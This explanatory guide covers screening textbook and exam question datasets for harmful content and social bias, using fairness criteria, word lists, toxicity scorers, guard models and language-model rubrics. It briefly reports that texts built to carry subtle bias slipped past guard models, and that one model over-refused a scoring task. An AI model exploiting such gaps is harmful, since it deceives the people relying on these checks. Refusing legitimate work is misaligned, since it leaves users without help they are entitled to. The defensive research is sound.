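# Screening Question Datasets Made from Textbooks and Exams for Harmful Content and Social Bias

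## What textbook-derived question datasets are and what they are screened for

A textbook-derived dataset is a machine-readable collection of questions taken from or closely modelled on those in textbooks, exercise books, exam papers or question banks. Developers use these datasets to train and test language models, the AI systems that read and write text. The datasets vary greatly in size. Wei, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *CMATH*, gathered about 1,700 word problems from Chinese primary-school exercise books and exams, while Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, extracted 651,840 questions from some 12,800 university-level books.

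An item is one entry in such a collection. It consists of the question text and any accompanying material, which may include a reading passage, a picture, answer options and the answer key (the record of the right answer). Screening is the search for harmful or biased items by people, software or both. It is an audit if the people doing it record their method and results so that others can judge them. Many dataset makers state that they found nothing offensive, as in *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean test set of 287 questions. Readers need to know what kind of check could support such a claim.

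### From the book to the dataset

The source of a dataset determines much of what a screener will find in it. For *EduQG*, Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues (2022) collected 43,578 questions through the public API of OpenStax, a Rice University project that publishes free textbooks. To avoid questions that require mathematics, they left out physics, statistics and algebra. They also kept only multiple-choice questions, which left 5,018. Two linguistics students then matched the questions to the passages that answer them, and the team dropped any that needed arithmetic, an opinion or a chart, or that the students could not answer from the book. The final dataset has 3,397 items. Its books include sociology, psychology, anatomy and American history, so the selection probably raised the share of questions about people, and so of sensitive ones.

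Other sources are textbooks only in a loose sense. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) took reading questions from English exams on three free Chinese websites. Teachers wrote the exams for pupils aged 12 to 18. Fan and colleagues collected PDF files from the web and used a language model to classify each book by subject and level. Questions also keep the vocabulary and assumptions of the year they were written, and exam archives can go back many years. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used fifteen years of Taiwanese national examinations for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*.

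Next the makers must extract the questions from the source. This is fairly easy with web pages. Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, built the ScienceQA dataset by downloading school science problems from IXL Learning, an online learning platform, and using simple rules to split each one into question, hint, picture, options, answer, solution and lecture (a short lesson on the topic). Printed pages and many PDF files need optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of text into text. One misread letter can turn a harmless word into an obscene one, or change a slur so that a word list no longer matches it.

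Errors in answer keys are harder to notice. The Taiwanese keys come as grids, and Huang and colleagues found that a shift of one cell gives every question its neighbour's answer. They noticed this only by checking individual questions by hand. If such a shift gave the wrong answer to a question asking which of four claims about ethnic groups is a myth, the item would present the myth as fact even though its wording was unchanged.

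Datasets differ in how they handle questions with pictures. RACE and CMATH exclude them all. ScienceQA keeps them, and they make up 10,332 of its 21,208 items, so a check that reads only text does not fully examine nearly half of the dataset. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which draws on Brazilian university entrance exams, a model writes captions that replace the pictures when other models take the test. A caption can omit something objectionable in a picture, or add a guess about somebody's sex or origin that the picture does not support.

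The datasets are also screened for duplicates, because textbooks share exercises and examiners reuse questions. Gupta (2025) points out in *OpenStaxQA* that OpenStax, for example, has two versions of its chemistry book. Of 629,343 raw items from the Taiwanese exam papers, 265,736 were reprints from an earlier year. Finished datasets also contain repetition. In ScienceQA, 17,798 items share 261 lectures, about 68 items per lecture, so one bad lecture would spoil dozens of items. This sharing also makes screening easier, since a person can read 261 short lectures in a day.

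The last step is formatting, which may change the wording. Lu and colleagues mostly rearranged the material, shuffling the answer options and keeping one correct answer where there were several. Hadifar and colleagues had their two linguists write a second version of every question, turning ordinary questions into fill-the-gap sentences and the reverse, so half of the question texts in EduQG never appeared in a textbook. Fan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the questions, filling in missing context and explanations. A model trained on the questions without this step averaged 13 per cent on their tests, against 58 per cent with it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), models write entirely new questions from textbook chapters, and the team deliberately leaves out the books' own exercises. Any checks the original publisher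 made do not cover sentences that a paid worker or a model added later.

Lai and colleagues cut their dataset from 519,878 questions to 97,687 during cleaning, but none of their rules concerned offensive content. The rules removed questions without exactly four options, questions with images or tables, questions that mention underlining or paragraphs, duplicate articles, and answers that two OCR programs read differently.

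### Training and testing

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that the model reproduces the examples more closely. One offensive question among hundreds of thousands probably changes little, but a pattern across thousands of questions is more serious because models learn patterns. Gupta warns that language models reflect biases in their training data, and that models trained further on textbook questions can do so as well. EduQG, for example, is meant for training models that write exam questions, so a bias in its questions could reappear in new ones that pupils read.

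A single offensive item can matter in a test set even if it would have no noticeable effect in a training set. Models don't learn from items used only for testing, but those items can distort scores and harm the people who read them. If the answer key marks a stereotype as correct, a model gains a point for agreeing with it and loses one for refusing. People see test items too, as when Lu and colleagues paid crowd workers to answer all 4,241 test questions in ScienceQA to get a human score for comparison.

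In practice, the same dataset can be used for both training and testing. RACE, EduQG and ScienceQA each have a training part and a test part. Wei and colleagues intended CMATH for testing only, but others could still train on the published file. A screener who does not control how a dataset will be used should check it for both uses.

### Harmful content and social bias

Harmful content is material that a reader can recognize as objectionable from a single item, such as pornography, a slur or a demeaning statement about a group. In an invented example, a reading passage describes a market town, the question is why a trader locked his cart, and one option reads, "Because people from the hill villages are born thieves." The answer key may well mark this option as wrong, but the sentence is still in the dataset.

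Social bias is a skew in how the items portray groups of people or leave them out, and it may show only across many items. For example, nobody would remove this invented problem: "A nurse gives each of her 12 patients 3 tablets. How many tablets does she need?" But if a dataset had 300 problems about nurses and 300 about engineers, and every nurse was a woman and every engineer a man, the dataset would be skewed even though no single problem was at fault. A reviewer reading one item at a time could approve all 600, so finding the skew requires counting the women and men in each job.

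### Why a published textbook is no guarantee

Textbooks are a cleaner source than the open web. *MALAMUTE* (Shaier, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes how subject experts write the OpenStax books, which then go through several rounds of peer review. Web pages have no such review. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify three million pages from three large web collections that developers use for training. The model classified 4.1 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl as toxic, 3.9 per cent in FineWeb and 2.1 per cent in C4. Over half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual. The study did not count textbooks, but school publishers seem very unlikely to let pornography through at a similar rate.

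They also counted pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting harm, such as health advice on self-injury, and found that these made up between 3.4 and 10.6 per cent. Textbooks are likely to contain a lot of this kind of text. A sociology chapter has to mention racism and an anatomy chapter has to name the genitals, and a crude filter will flag the questions on both.

Textbooks do much worse on social bias. Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, ran text analysis over 1,255 English-language schoolbooks and other learning materials from 34 countries, most of them from government publishers. Women and girls appeared less often than men and boys in 28 of the countries. The books associated women more with the home and appearance, and showed them in jobs such as nurse, teacher and housekeeper. Islam and Asadullah (2018), in *Gender stereotypes and education*,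 included pictures in their count and found a female share of 40.4 per cent in government textbooks from Malaysia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh. *Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World* (2025) also reports inequality across English textbooks, in forms that differ between cultures.

These studies cover whole books and give no figures for any particular dataset. A book's exercises may be more or less balanced than its chapters. The studies do show that a ministry can approve a book with a marked skew, and that such a skew, unlike the single passages behind most textbook scandals, can go unnoticed in ordinary editing.

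### Four measures of a check

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 items, 50 of them truly problematic, and someone runs a filter over it. The numbers are invented.

| | Truly problematic | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Four measures describe the result:

- The detection rate is the share of truly problematic items that the check flags: 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.
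- The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the check flags wrongly: 199 of 9,950, or 2 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly problematic: 40 of 239, or about 17 per cent.
- Prevalence is the share of all items in the dataset that are truly problematic: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5 per cent.

The low precision may surprise, given a filter that is wrong about only one acceptable item in fifty. It follows from the low prevalence. With d for the detection rate, f for the false alarm rate and p for prevalence,

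precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

If the prevalence rises to 4 per cent, close to what Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl, the same filter's precision rises to 62.5 per cent. Precision therefore depends on both the filter and the dataset. Mendu and colleagues measured a precision of 87 per cent and a detection rate of 79 per cent on their test set of 491 pages. They had chosen those pages to represent every kind of harm, and as many as a third were toxic, so there is no reason to expect the same method to reach 87 per cent precision on schoolbook questions.

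Accuracy, the share of all items that a check sorts correctly, is nearly useless here because a filter that flags nothing would score 99.5 per cent, while the filter in the table scores 97.9 per cent.

All four measures apply to checks that sort items one at a time, but not to checks for a skew like that of the nurses and engineers, which require counts over the whole dataset.

The detection rate is the hardest of the four to measure, because the 10 missed items are among 9,761 that nobody has a reason to check. Huang and colleagues had this problem with a filter for a different fault, questions that depend on a missing figure. They had tested the filter for false alarms, which are easy to see, and it removed 6,113 items. After the release, they noticed odd questions in some low-scoring subjects, rechecked all 148 subjects and withdrew 2,180 more items, about 1,870 of them because of a missing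 figure. The filter therefore caught at most about 77 per cent of the questions with missing figures, and less if the second check also missed some.

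## Deciding what counts as pornographic, racist or biased in teaching material

Reviewers must decide which items are truly problematic before anyone can calculate a detection rate, and the words "pornographic", "racist" and "biased" are not precise enough for that. One reviewer may call a labelled drawing of the genitals pornographic where another sees an ordinary biology question. For two reviewers to agree, they need a written criterion based on something they can point to in the item. The criterion must also specify when the subject justifies the content, and include an example of an item that should be flagged and one that should not.

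Test publishers have written such criteria for decades. They use them in fairness review, in which trained reviewers check test questions for offensive, upsetting or unfair content. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test publisher, began voluntary fairness reviews in the 1960s and made them compulsory in 1980. Its *Guidelines for Developing Fair Tests and Communications* (2022) sets out its rules. Smarter Balanced, a consortium of US states and territories that share school tests in English and mathematics, has a shorter set, the *Bias and Sensitivity Guidelines* (2021). It ends with 55 sample questions and excerpts, each with a verdict and a reason.

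### What test publishers look for

Both sets of rules start from the purpose of the test. They count material as unfair if the test does not need it and it hinders some groups more than others, either because those groups lack some knowledge or because the material upsets them.

Both negative and flattering stereotypes count. ETS's examples include the phrase "women's work" and the word "surprisingly" when it describes someone not fitting a stereotype. Smarter Balanced rejects a sentence saying that, surprisingly, a girl won the math contest. ETS also tells writers not to use stereotypes as wrong answer options, because a pupil who picks one believes it and may take the test as support for that belief. The option about thieving hill villagers breaks this rule.

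Demeaning language includes derogatory names for groups, claims that one group is more honest or better-looking than another, and phrases such as "culturally deprived", which treat one group as the norm. Some of it is coded. For example, ETS warns that neo-Nazis use 88 to mean "Heil Hitler". But in a mathematics dataset 88 will nearly always be just a number, so a reviewer should flag it only if it looks out of place, for instance on a shirt in a picture.

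ETS lists 44 upsetting topics that test writers should avoid unless the test needs them, including suicide, torture, genitalia, contraception and eugenics. Smarter Balanced adds ghosts and human pregnancy, and asks for care with junk food, spiders and couples dancing. Both are cautious because a child in an exam is anxious, short of time and unable to talk to anyone about a question that upsets them.

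Requiring knowledge that only some groups have is a different kind of fault. For example, an item meant to test multiplication might ask for the number of metres in 1.8 kilometres. Pupils who multiply well but do not know the metric system will get it wrong, and ETS considers the item unfair to any group that knows the system less well than others. Smarter Balanced rejects a question about the chance of drawing an ace that does not give the number of aces or cards in the deck.

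A dataset screener should not copy these lists whole. Stereotypes and demeaning language matter however people use the dataset. Upsetting topics, such as spider bites, and unneeded knowledge matter mainly when people will answer the questions, or when a model trained on them will write new ones for pupils. It is best to give these last two faults their own categories, so that questions about spider bites are not counted together with slurs.

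### When the subject justifies the content

ETS allows any topic that is important for what the test measures, unless an equally important topic would be more suitable. In practice, this allows more in tests of subject knowledge than in tests of skills. Almost any passage can test reading, so a reading test doesn't need a detailed account of a disease, but an exam for doctors does. Smarter Balanced would keep Harry Harlow's experiments, which separated infant monkeys from their mothers, out of an English test but allow them in a psychology test. A reviewer of a textbook-derived dataset therefore needs to know each item's subject, and has to guess it if the file mixes subjects without labels.

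Whether an item is acceptable also depends on how directly and how fully it treats a topic. ETS accepts a mathematics question about the average speed of a car, even though some pupils have been in crashes, but not one about the average number of children killed in car accidents. A statement that a cat killed a bird may be acceptable, but a graphic description would not be. Reviewers can also be too strict. Smarter Balanced warns against "overextending" the rules, for example by objecting to a picture of a mother and child because it might upset a pupil who has lost a parent.

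ETS is stricter with its own writing than with published texts, which it may be unable to change. The same distinction is useful for datasets in which paid workers or models have reworded the questions. Dataset makers can defend an outdated phrase as authentic if it comes from a quoted novel, but not if a worker or model added it while rewording a question.

### Standards differ by country

ETS (2016) wrote a separate manual, *International Principles for the Fairness of Assessments*, for test makers outside the United States. It has few fixed rules. No test should express or incite hatred or contempt for people because of their race, gender, religion, disability or similar traits, and no test should offend or upset people unnecessarily. What people find offensive varies between countries. Tests for Qatar are likely to need a different list of topics from tests for the United States, and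 in some countries a test must not criticise the royal family. Americans are so divided over abortion that ETS advises leaving it out unless the test requires it, as a licensing test for nurses might.

American rules can look just as local to people in other countries. Smarter Balanced rejects a sentence saying that drivers of gas-guzzling cars contribute to global warming, because it takes sides in a controversy. It also keeps human evolution out of its English and mathematics tests. A reviewer of Brazilian or Taiwanese exam questions may see no reason to adopt either rule.

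ETS recommends that each country write its own criteria with a group that includes teachers and people from its main regions and its ethnic and religious groups. The group accepts, changes or rejects each of the American rules. To learn the criteria, reviewers need to apply them to borderline items and discuss where they differ, because reading them is not enough. If the same dispute keeps coming back, the rule is probably unclear. Dataset makers can do this on a small scale by trying draft criteria on a few dozen borderline items and rewriting every rule that reviewers apply differently. They should also keep the local rules separate from the general ones, so that users in another country can replace the local rules.

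### Racism without a slur

UNESCO's *Unmasking racism* (2024) is a guide for textbook authors that draws on studies of textbooks from many parts of the world. It defines racism as dividing people into supposed races with fixed traits and linking that division to power. The word "race" need not appear, because a text can use "culture" or "religion" in the same way, by treating everyone in a group as alike and unable to change.

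Some of the forms that UNESCO describes are visible in a single item. One is the flattering stereotype, such as the idea that people of Asian descent are naturally good at science. Another is a national "we" that leaves out part of the nation. The invented question "Why do immigrants find it hard to respect our traditions?" contains no offensive word, but "our" excludes any immigrant pupil, and the question presupposes that immigrants in general lack respect.

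Other forms appear only across many items. Textbooks may show white people in a wider range of roles than others, mention indigenous peoples only in connection with the past, or leave out a minority altogether. Finding these forms requires counting, as with the all-female nurses.

UNESCO offers 13 guiding questions, such as "Who is speaking?" and "Who is overlooked?" They help an author notice a problem, but two reviewers could easily answer them differently, so a screener has to turn them into narrower rules. "Who is speaking?" could become "Flag an item that uses 'we' or 'our' for a nation or majority and sets other residents apart from it." This rule catches less than the original question, but reviewers can check it against the item's wording.

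### Hard cases

A workable definition of pornographic content is the depiction of sexual acts or bodies in more sexual detail than the question needs. Pornography is meant to arouse, but a reviewer can judge excess detail more easily than intent. A biology question that shows a labelled drawing of the female reproductive organs and asks for the name of one part is acceptable, because nobody can test this knowledge without naming or showing the organs. The same drawing would be out of place as decoration for a problem about fractions, but it still would not be pornographic.

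A sex-education question about which method of contraception also protects against infection is acceptable in a health course. Both American lists include contraception, but it is the subject of the course. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, warn that crudely removing words such as "sex" and "gay" can exclude the language whole communities use to discuss sexual health. If a country bars the topic from its schools, the reviewer should record that as a local restriction, because the item is still not pornographic.

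A real worksheet is harder to judge. Settles (2022), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traced it to Clint Clark, an Ohio teacher who combined algebra with the life of the writer Maya Angelou for a course that dealt with human trafficking and sexual abuse. One question mentioned that her mother's boyfriend had assaulted her when she was a child, and another that she had worked as a prostitute. Clark sold the worksheet online with a warning not to set it as homework. It later reached pupils in Pennsylvania and Missouri, and school officials in both places apologised. The questions are neither pornographic nor racist, but they are still unsuitable as algebra items, because algebra questions don't need to mention a child's assault and the course that explained why these did is missing. Items in a dataset can lose their context in the same way.

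A history item might quote a speech in which a nineteenth-century politician used a slur, and ask which policy the speech defended. This is acceptable if the item names the speaker and the date. ETS permits derogatory terms in historical material only when the material is very important to the test and nothing more suitable is available, and UNESCO asks authors to put primary sources in context. The same speech would be unacceptable in a grammar exercise, because the exercise could use any other text. The history item would also be unacceptable if the extraction software had dropped the speaker's name, since the slur would then read as the textbook's own words. Some items are unacceptable because of the task they set. For example, Smarter Balanced accepts slavery as a topic but rejects an exercise in which pupils imagine themselves as newly captured slaves and describe the voyage.

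ETS lists eugenics, the attempt to "improve" a population by controlling who has children, among the topics it avoids. A history item may still ask which movement persuaded governments to sterilise people they considered unfit. An item that asks how a nation can improve its stock, with "prevent the unfit from having children" as the right answer, is unacceptable in any subject. The two items may use mostly the same words, so a reviewer has to read the answer key. Old biology books need particular attention because UNESCO reports that some textbooks still present race in outdated biological terms.

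The word problem "Three women cook rice for 60 wedding guests. Each guest eats 150 grams. How much rice do they need?" passes, but the reviewer should tag it as showing women in a traditional activity so that such items can be counted across the dataset. It would fail by itself only if it stated a rule, for example that cooking is women's work. Smarter Balanced similarly accepts a question about Sarah cleaning her bedroom if it appears beside questions that show women in nontraditional work, but not if many others show girls cleaning. ETS asks only that traditional activities not "greatly predominate", and does not require an even split. Since ETS's phrase doesn't specify a number, a screener should set one before counting, so that the result cannot influence the choice.

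### Who decides: Florida in 2022

In April 2022 Florida rejected 54 of the 132 mathematics textbooks publishers had submitted for its schools. According to the Florida Department of Education's *Florida Rejects Publishers’ Attempts to Indoctrinate Students* (2022), 28 contained prohibited topics or unsolicited teaching strategies, 12 did not match the state's new standards, and 14 had both faults. The department objected to critical race theory, Common Core (a set of school standards that Florida was abandoning) and social-emotional learning, which covers skills such as empathy. The state defines critical race theory as the idea that racism is embedded in American society and law in order to uphold white supremacy.

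Governor Ron DeSantis argued that mathematics lessons should keep ideology out and teach children to get the right answer. The department added that it had told publishers in June 2021 to leave out social-emotional learning, and that they could appeal or revise their books. The state has a reasonable case for its authority here because it pays for schoolbooks with public money and its governor answers to voters.

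Critics objected mainly to the lack of reasons for the rejections. Publishers told ABC News that they did not know why the state had rejected their books (Alfonseca, 2022, *Textbook publishers left in the dark after Florida rejects long list*). The education news site The 74 found that one second-grade book had scored well on the standards but was marked "yes" under "Inclusion of Special Topics", with no topic named. The department did publish four cropped examples. According to Settles, one was a bar graph of racial prejudice by age group, and another asked pupils to practise empathy with classmates. DeSantis's press secretary defended the rejections with a picture of the Maya Angelou worksheet, but Settles found no evidence that any rejected book contained it.

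The reviewers' forms gave the critics further evidence. Ceballos and Brugal (2022), in *Florida rejected dozens of math textbooks*, examined nearly 6,000 pages of these forms. Only 3 of the 125 reviewers judged that a book broke the rule on critical race theory, and they named four books in total. This does not fully refute the state, which included some books with social-emotional learning among the 42 it said contained prohibited topics or strategies. But 90 of the 516 reviews answered only the question about critical race theory, and the state later approved 19 of the 54 rejected books without specifying what the publishers had changed.

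The forms also show how badly the criterion worked. FOX 35's *Florida textbook reviews* reports that reviewers rated, from 1 to 5, how well the materials aligned with the rule that prohibits critical race theory. Ceballos and Brugal found one reviewer who objected to a lesson stating that racism and poverty still exist in the United States. Another wrote only "intermarriage" yet gave the book a 4, and the state rejected it. A third considered the rule satisfied because most pictures showed white people, "unless sports-related", a pattern that would count as a fault under the UNESCO guidelines.

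In *Are Math Textbooks Really Indoctrinating Kids?*, Pruitt-Britton and Walkington (2022) examined 1,041 story problems from ten top-rated eighth-grade textbooks and found no reference to race or social justice. They did find gender stereotypes, such as a girl who starts a babysitting business and a man who pays for his girlfriend's dinner. Most people in the pictures were white and had no visible disability. The study is good evidence against a general claim that math textbooks indoctrinate children, but weaker evidence about Florida's list. It covered only the sections on proportions and linear equations in one grade, while Florida rejected the largest share of books in the primary grades.

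The two sides count different things as faults, so more reading would not have ended the dispute. Florida objected to certain treatments of race, while Pruitt-Britton and Walkington objected to its absence. UNESCO goes further and wants educational materials to teach about structural racism, so no dataset can satisfy all three. The disagreement extended to social studies in 2023, when Florida rejected more than 30 textbooks and asked for edits to more than 40 (Najarro, 2023, *Florida Rejects Social Studies Textbooks, Requests Edits for Others*).

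Kirk and colleagues cite scholars who think the people targeted by harmful content should have the main say in what counts as harmful, since privileged people are poorly placed to recognise it. They also cite a study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. These are good reasons to include members of the groups concerned when writing criteria, though they will sometimes disagree with one another. Dataset makers should name whoever wrote the criteria and give a specific reason for every flag. Florida did not do this for its textbooks, and outsiders could not check most of its decisions.

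### A sample page of criteria

These criteria would suit a dataset of school questions in several subjects. When reviewers flag an item, they name the category and quote the words or describe the part of the picture that meets the definition. What to do with the item is a separate decision. Reviewers mark items under the last row only so that they can be counted. Some examples come from ETS and Smarter Balanced, and the others are invented.

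| Category | Definition | Example: flag | Counterexample: do not flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic content | Shows or describes sexual acts or bodies in more sexual detail than the question needs. Any sexualised picture or description of a child counts, whatever the subject. | A reading passage dwells on a couple undressing, and the question asks what time they came home. | A biology item asks for the name of a part in a drawing of the reproductive organs. |
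| Slur | Uses a derogatory name for a group, except in an attributed quotation that the question is about. | A grammar item asks for the plural of a slur. | A history item quotes a named politician's speech of 1858, slur included, and asks which policy it defended. |
| Demeaning claim | States or implies, in the text or any answer option, that a group is inferior, criminal, dirty or stupid, unless the item tests whether pupils can recognise the claim as false. | "Because people from the hill villages are born thieves", as a wrong option in a reading test. | A sociology item asks which of four claims about ethnic groups is a myth, and the key is correct. |
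| Stereotype | Presents a trait or role as natural or typical for a group, even a flattering one. | "Surprisingly, a girl won the math contest." | "Aisha won the math contest by 9 points. Ben scored 39. What was her score?" |
| Group set apart | Uses "we" or "our" for a nation or majority and sets other residents apart from it. | "Why do immigrants find it hard to respect our traditions?" | "Give two reasons why Italians moved to Argentina in the 1890s." |
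| Upsetting detail | Mentions death, violence, abuse or serious illness directly when the subject does not need it. | A mathematics item asks for the average number of children killed in car accidents each year. | A mathematics item asks for the average speed of a car. |
| Unneeded knowledge | Requires knowledge from outside the subject that some groups are less likely to have. | A probability item asks for the chance of drawing an ace and does not describe the deck. | The same item states that the deck has 52 cards and 4 aces. |
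| Role (for counting only) | Shows a person in a job or household task that people commonly associate with one sex or ethnic group. | Sarah spends 30 minutes a week cleaning her bedroom. | A train covers 60 kilometres in 40 minutes. |

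## Running word lists, toxicity classifiers and guard models over the questions

One person spending 30 seconds on each question needs about 167 hours to read 20,000 of them, so teams usually start with software. A few models were trained on test publishers' own decisions, but developers built the other available tools for different work, such as moderating online comments or stopping chatbots from answering dangerous requests. Their published scores are therefore a poor guide to how well they will work on textbook questions.

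### Word lists

The simplest filter flags any item that contains a word from a list of slurs, obscenities and sexual terms. It is fast, gives the same result every time, and shows which word caused the flag. It works well for slurs and obscenities in their usual spelling.

The main weakness of word lists is that they ignore context. The developers of C4, one of the web collections in Mendu and colleagues' study, removed every page containing any word on a public list of "bad words". Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe this practice in *Toxicity of the Commons* and show how it would affect older material. In one collection of historical newspapers, they found many uses of "bitch", all referring to a female dog or another animal. Biology and farming questions also use such words.

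A screener can adapt the word list to the material. *EGS* (2026), a safety system for educational chatbots, ranked candidate keywords by risk and kept the top 5 per cent, which experts then revised into a list of 350 entries. "Having sex", "hate speech" and "commit crimes" had all scored high, but pupils need these phrases to ask about health and law, for example how hate speech differs from free speech. *EGS* removed such entries or gave them less weight. A screener of question datasets can do the same by running the list over a few hundred items from each subject and dropping words that match only harmless ones. Slurs should stay on the list even if most matches are historical quotations, because a reviewer still has to check that the item names the speaker.

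A word list misses harmful text that contains no listed word. "Because people from the hill villages are born thieves" passes, and so does a slur that OCR has misread. Matching parts of words catches some misspellings but also flags "sextant" and "Essex". Lists do not transfer well between languages. "Negro" is the ordinary Spanish word for black, so an English list would flag a Spanish question about colours. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a listed string can appear by accident across two adjacent words.

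### Toxicity scorers

A toxicity scorer is a fairly small language model trained on online comments that people have labelled. Detoxify, a free and widely used one, gives each text several scores between 0 and 1 for kinds of toxicity such as insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on a group. The user chooses the score above which to flag a text. Because the scale comes from the comments in the training data, a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of textbook questions with that score are toxic.

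*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for cleaning training data, uses two thresholds. It accepts a text if the highest of six Detoxify scores is below the lower threshold, 0.1 in its example, and rejects the text if that score is above the upper one. A language model can judge the cases in between. For clinical, legal and social science material, *CuratorKIT* recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2, since such texts often discuss sensitive topics without being toxic. This saves money, but an item that scores 0.15, as a mildly worded stereotype easily could, is then accepted without being checked by the language model.

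*CuratorKIT* recommends the "unbiased" version of Detoxify for academic text. There is also a multilingual version, but its seven languages don't include Chinese or Korean, so it is unsuitable for CMATH or KLEAR. Detoxify cuts off each text after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 400 English words. In a reading item with a long passage, the question and answer options may come after the cut and get no score. It is safer to score the passage, the question and each option separately and keep the highest result.

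Old and scanned texts cause other errors. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing scorer on public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It gave 0.99 to Bible verses about forbidden foods and 0.97 to a French text about a church bell, which was full of capital letters and badly scanned accents. A newspaper report of a man attacking his mother with a razor also scored 0.99, although it described violence without promoting it. The team suspected that archaic language, capitals and words such as "fear" and "army" raised the scores. They chose these examples from the highest-scoring texts, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. A history dataset that quotes old sources would probably cause similar errors.

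### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, usually to check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Meta's Llama Guard takes a text and a list of forbidden categories, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category it violates. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", so anyone screening a dataset must decide whether to count it as a flag.

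*EduZone* (2026), which tests the safety of language models for schools, used both Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The team replaced Llama Guard's categories with definitions of educational risks, but could not do the same with Qwen3Guard, which does not support custom rules. For a screener with written criteria, support for custom rules may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. The default categories include hate and sexual content, but not flattering stereotypes or an assault mentioned in an algebra problem.

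A moderation tool's default categories can leave very large gaps. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes a test set based on guidance for AI use in American schools. Azure Content Safety, a Microsoft moderation service, detected on average 0.1 per cent of the violations in it, while LLM Guard, an open-source tool, detected 43.8 per cent. Many of these violations may lie outside what Microsoft designed its service to find, but a screener who reported "no flags" could have missed harmful questions for the same reason.

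False alarm rates vary widely. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98 per cent of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4 per cent of harmless clinical queries, while ShieldGemma blocked only 1.3 per cent. *PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of a new guard model blocked between 3.7 and 5.1 per cent of ordinary harmless queries on average, and that both tested versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more. On two test sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the new model blocked between 6.1 and 15.4 per cent. None of these figures comes from textbook questions. Arithmetic problems should cause fewer false alarms than the ordinary queries, while questions on health, crime and war may be closer to the prompts that look dangerous.

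*GLiGuard* (2026) gives some reasons for the errors of another guard model. The model flagged harmless prompts containing words such as "charge" and "punish", so it might flag physics questions about electric charge. It also sometimes treated the mention of a sensitive subject as support for harmful behaviour. But the developers thought many of the supposed false alarms were debatable, because human labellers should arguably have marked those prompts unsafe. Such labelling errors would inflate the measured false alarm rate.

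Subtle bias is harder for these tools to detect. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues warn in *ETHICS WHITEPAPER* (2024) that filters for openly offensive language can miss implied harm, including coded phrases that seem innocent. Cho, Kim and colleagues reported in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026) that texts built to carry a subtle bias passed guard models.

### A general language model with a scoring rubric

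A screener can also ask a general-purpose language model to apply written criteria. This suits teaching material better than the other methods because the model can consider the subject and the answer key. The prompt should contain the definitions, an example and counterexample for each category, and the whole item with its subject and answer key. The model returns a category, a score if the rubric has one, and the words that justify the flag. A simple program can then check that those words occur in the item.

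Arnett and colleagues designed a detailed rubric for old public-domain text. It covers discrimination by race or origin, by gender or sexuality, by religion and by disability, as well as violence. Each category gets a score from 0 to 3:

- 0: the text mentions stereotypes or violence, if at all, only in an objective way.
- 1: it implies a biased belief or suggests violence indirectly.
- 2: it clearly expresses a biased belief, but not aggressively.
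- 3: it openly promotes hatred, the superiority of one group, or violence.

The team scored 15 passages by hand and compared three language models' scores with their own. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high and refused to answer more often than the others. Llama 3.1's scores agreed well with the human scores, so the team used it to score two million passages. They then trained Celadon, a small classifier, to reproduce its scores. Celadon takes 5 minutes to score 100,000 passages, while Llama takes 205. A question dataset rarely needs the faster classifier, since even Llama would take only about 41 minutes to score 20,000 passages.

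The five scores are then added up. A total of 7 or more means "toxic". A total from 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 with zeros elsewhere, means "mild toxicity", and anything lower means "no toxicity". The team made the cut-offs lenient to preserve historical material, which was in limited supply. They would not work for exam questions. Two categories can add up to no more than 6, so a text that calls for violence against one race, with 3 for race and 3 for violence, is labelled only "mild toxicity". A question that clearly expresses a racist belief, with 2 for race and 0 for everything else, is labelled "no toxicity". Short questions usually offend in one way, so a screener should use the highest score instead of the total.

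Celadon's accuracy for disability was 98.5 per cent, but almost every passage scores 0 in that category. When the team gave more weight to the rarer scores, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent. Both figures measure agreement with Llama's scores, so they do not show how often people would agree with Celadon.

Vivoli, Bertini and Karatzas (2024), in *CoMix*, used a simpler scale on a dataset of 100 comic books. They had Llama 3 grade the words in each panel from −1 (no text) to 5 (highly offensive, racist or sexist). It classed 1.6 per cent of panels as "offensive" and 0.8 per cent as "highly offensive". The team then reread 370 of the panels in the top three classes and rated many as less offensive than the model had, which reduced the shares to 1.2 and 0.3 per cent.

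The paper reports "less than 0.5%" harmful content, but that figure matches only the highest class. The two offensive classes together make up 1.5%. Rereading the flagged panels corrects false alarms but doesn't find anything the model missed. Because the model received only the words, a racist caricature with a harmless caption would have passed.

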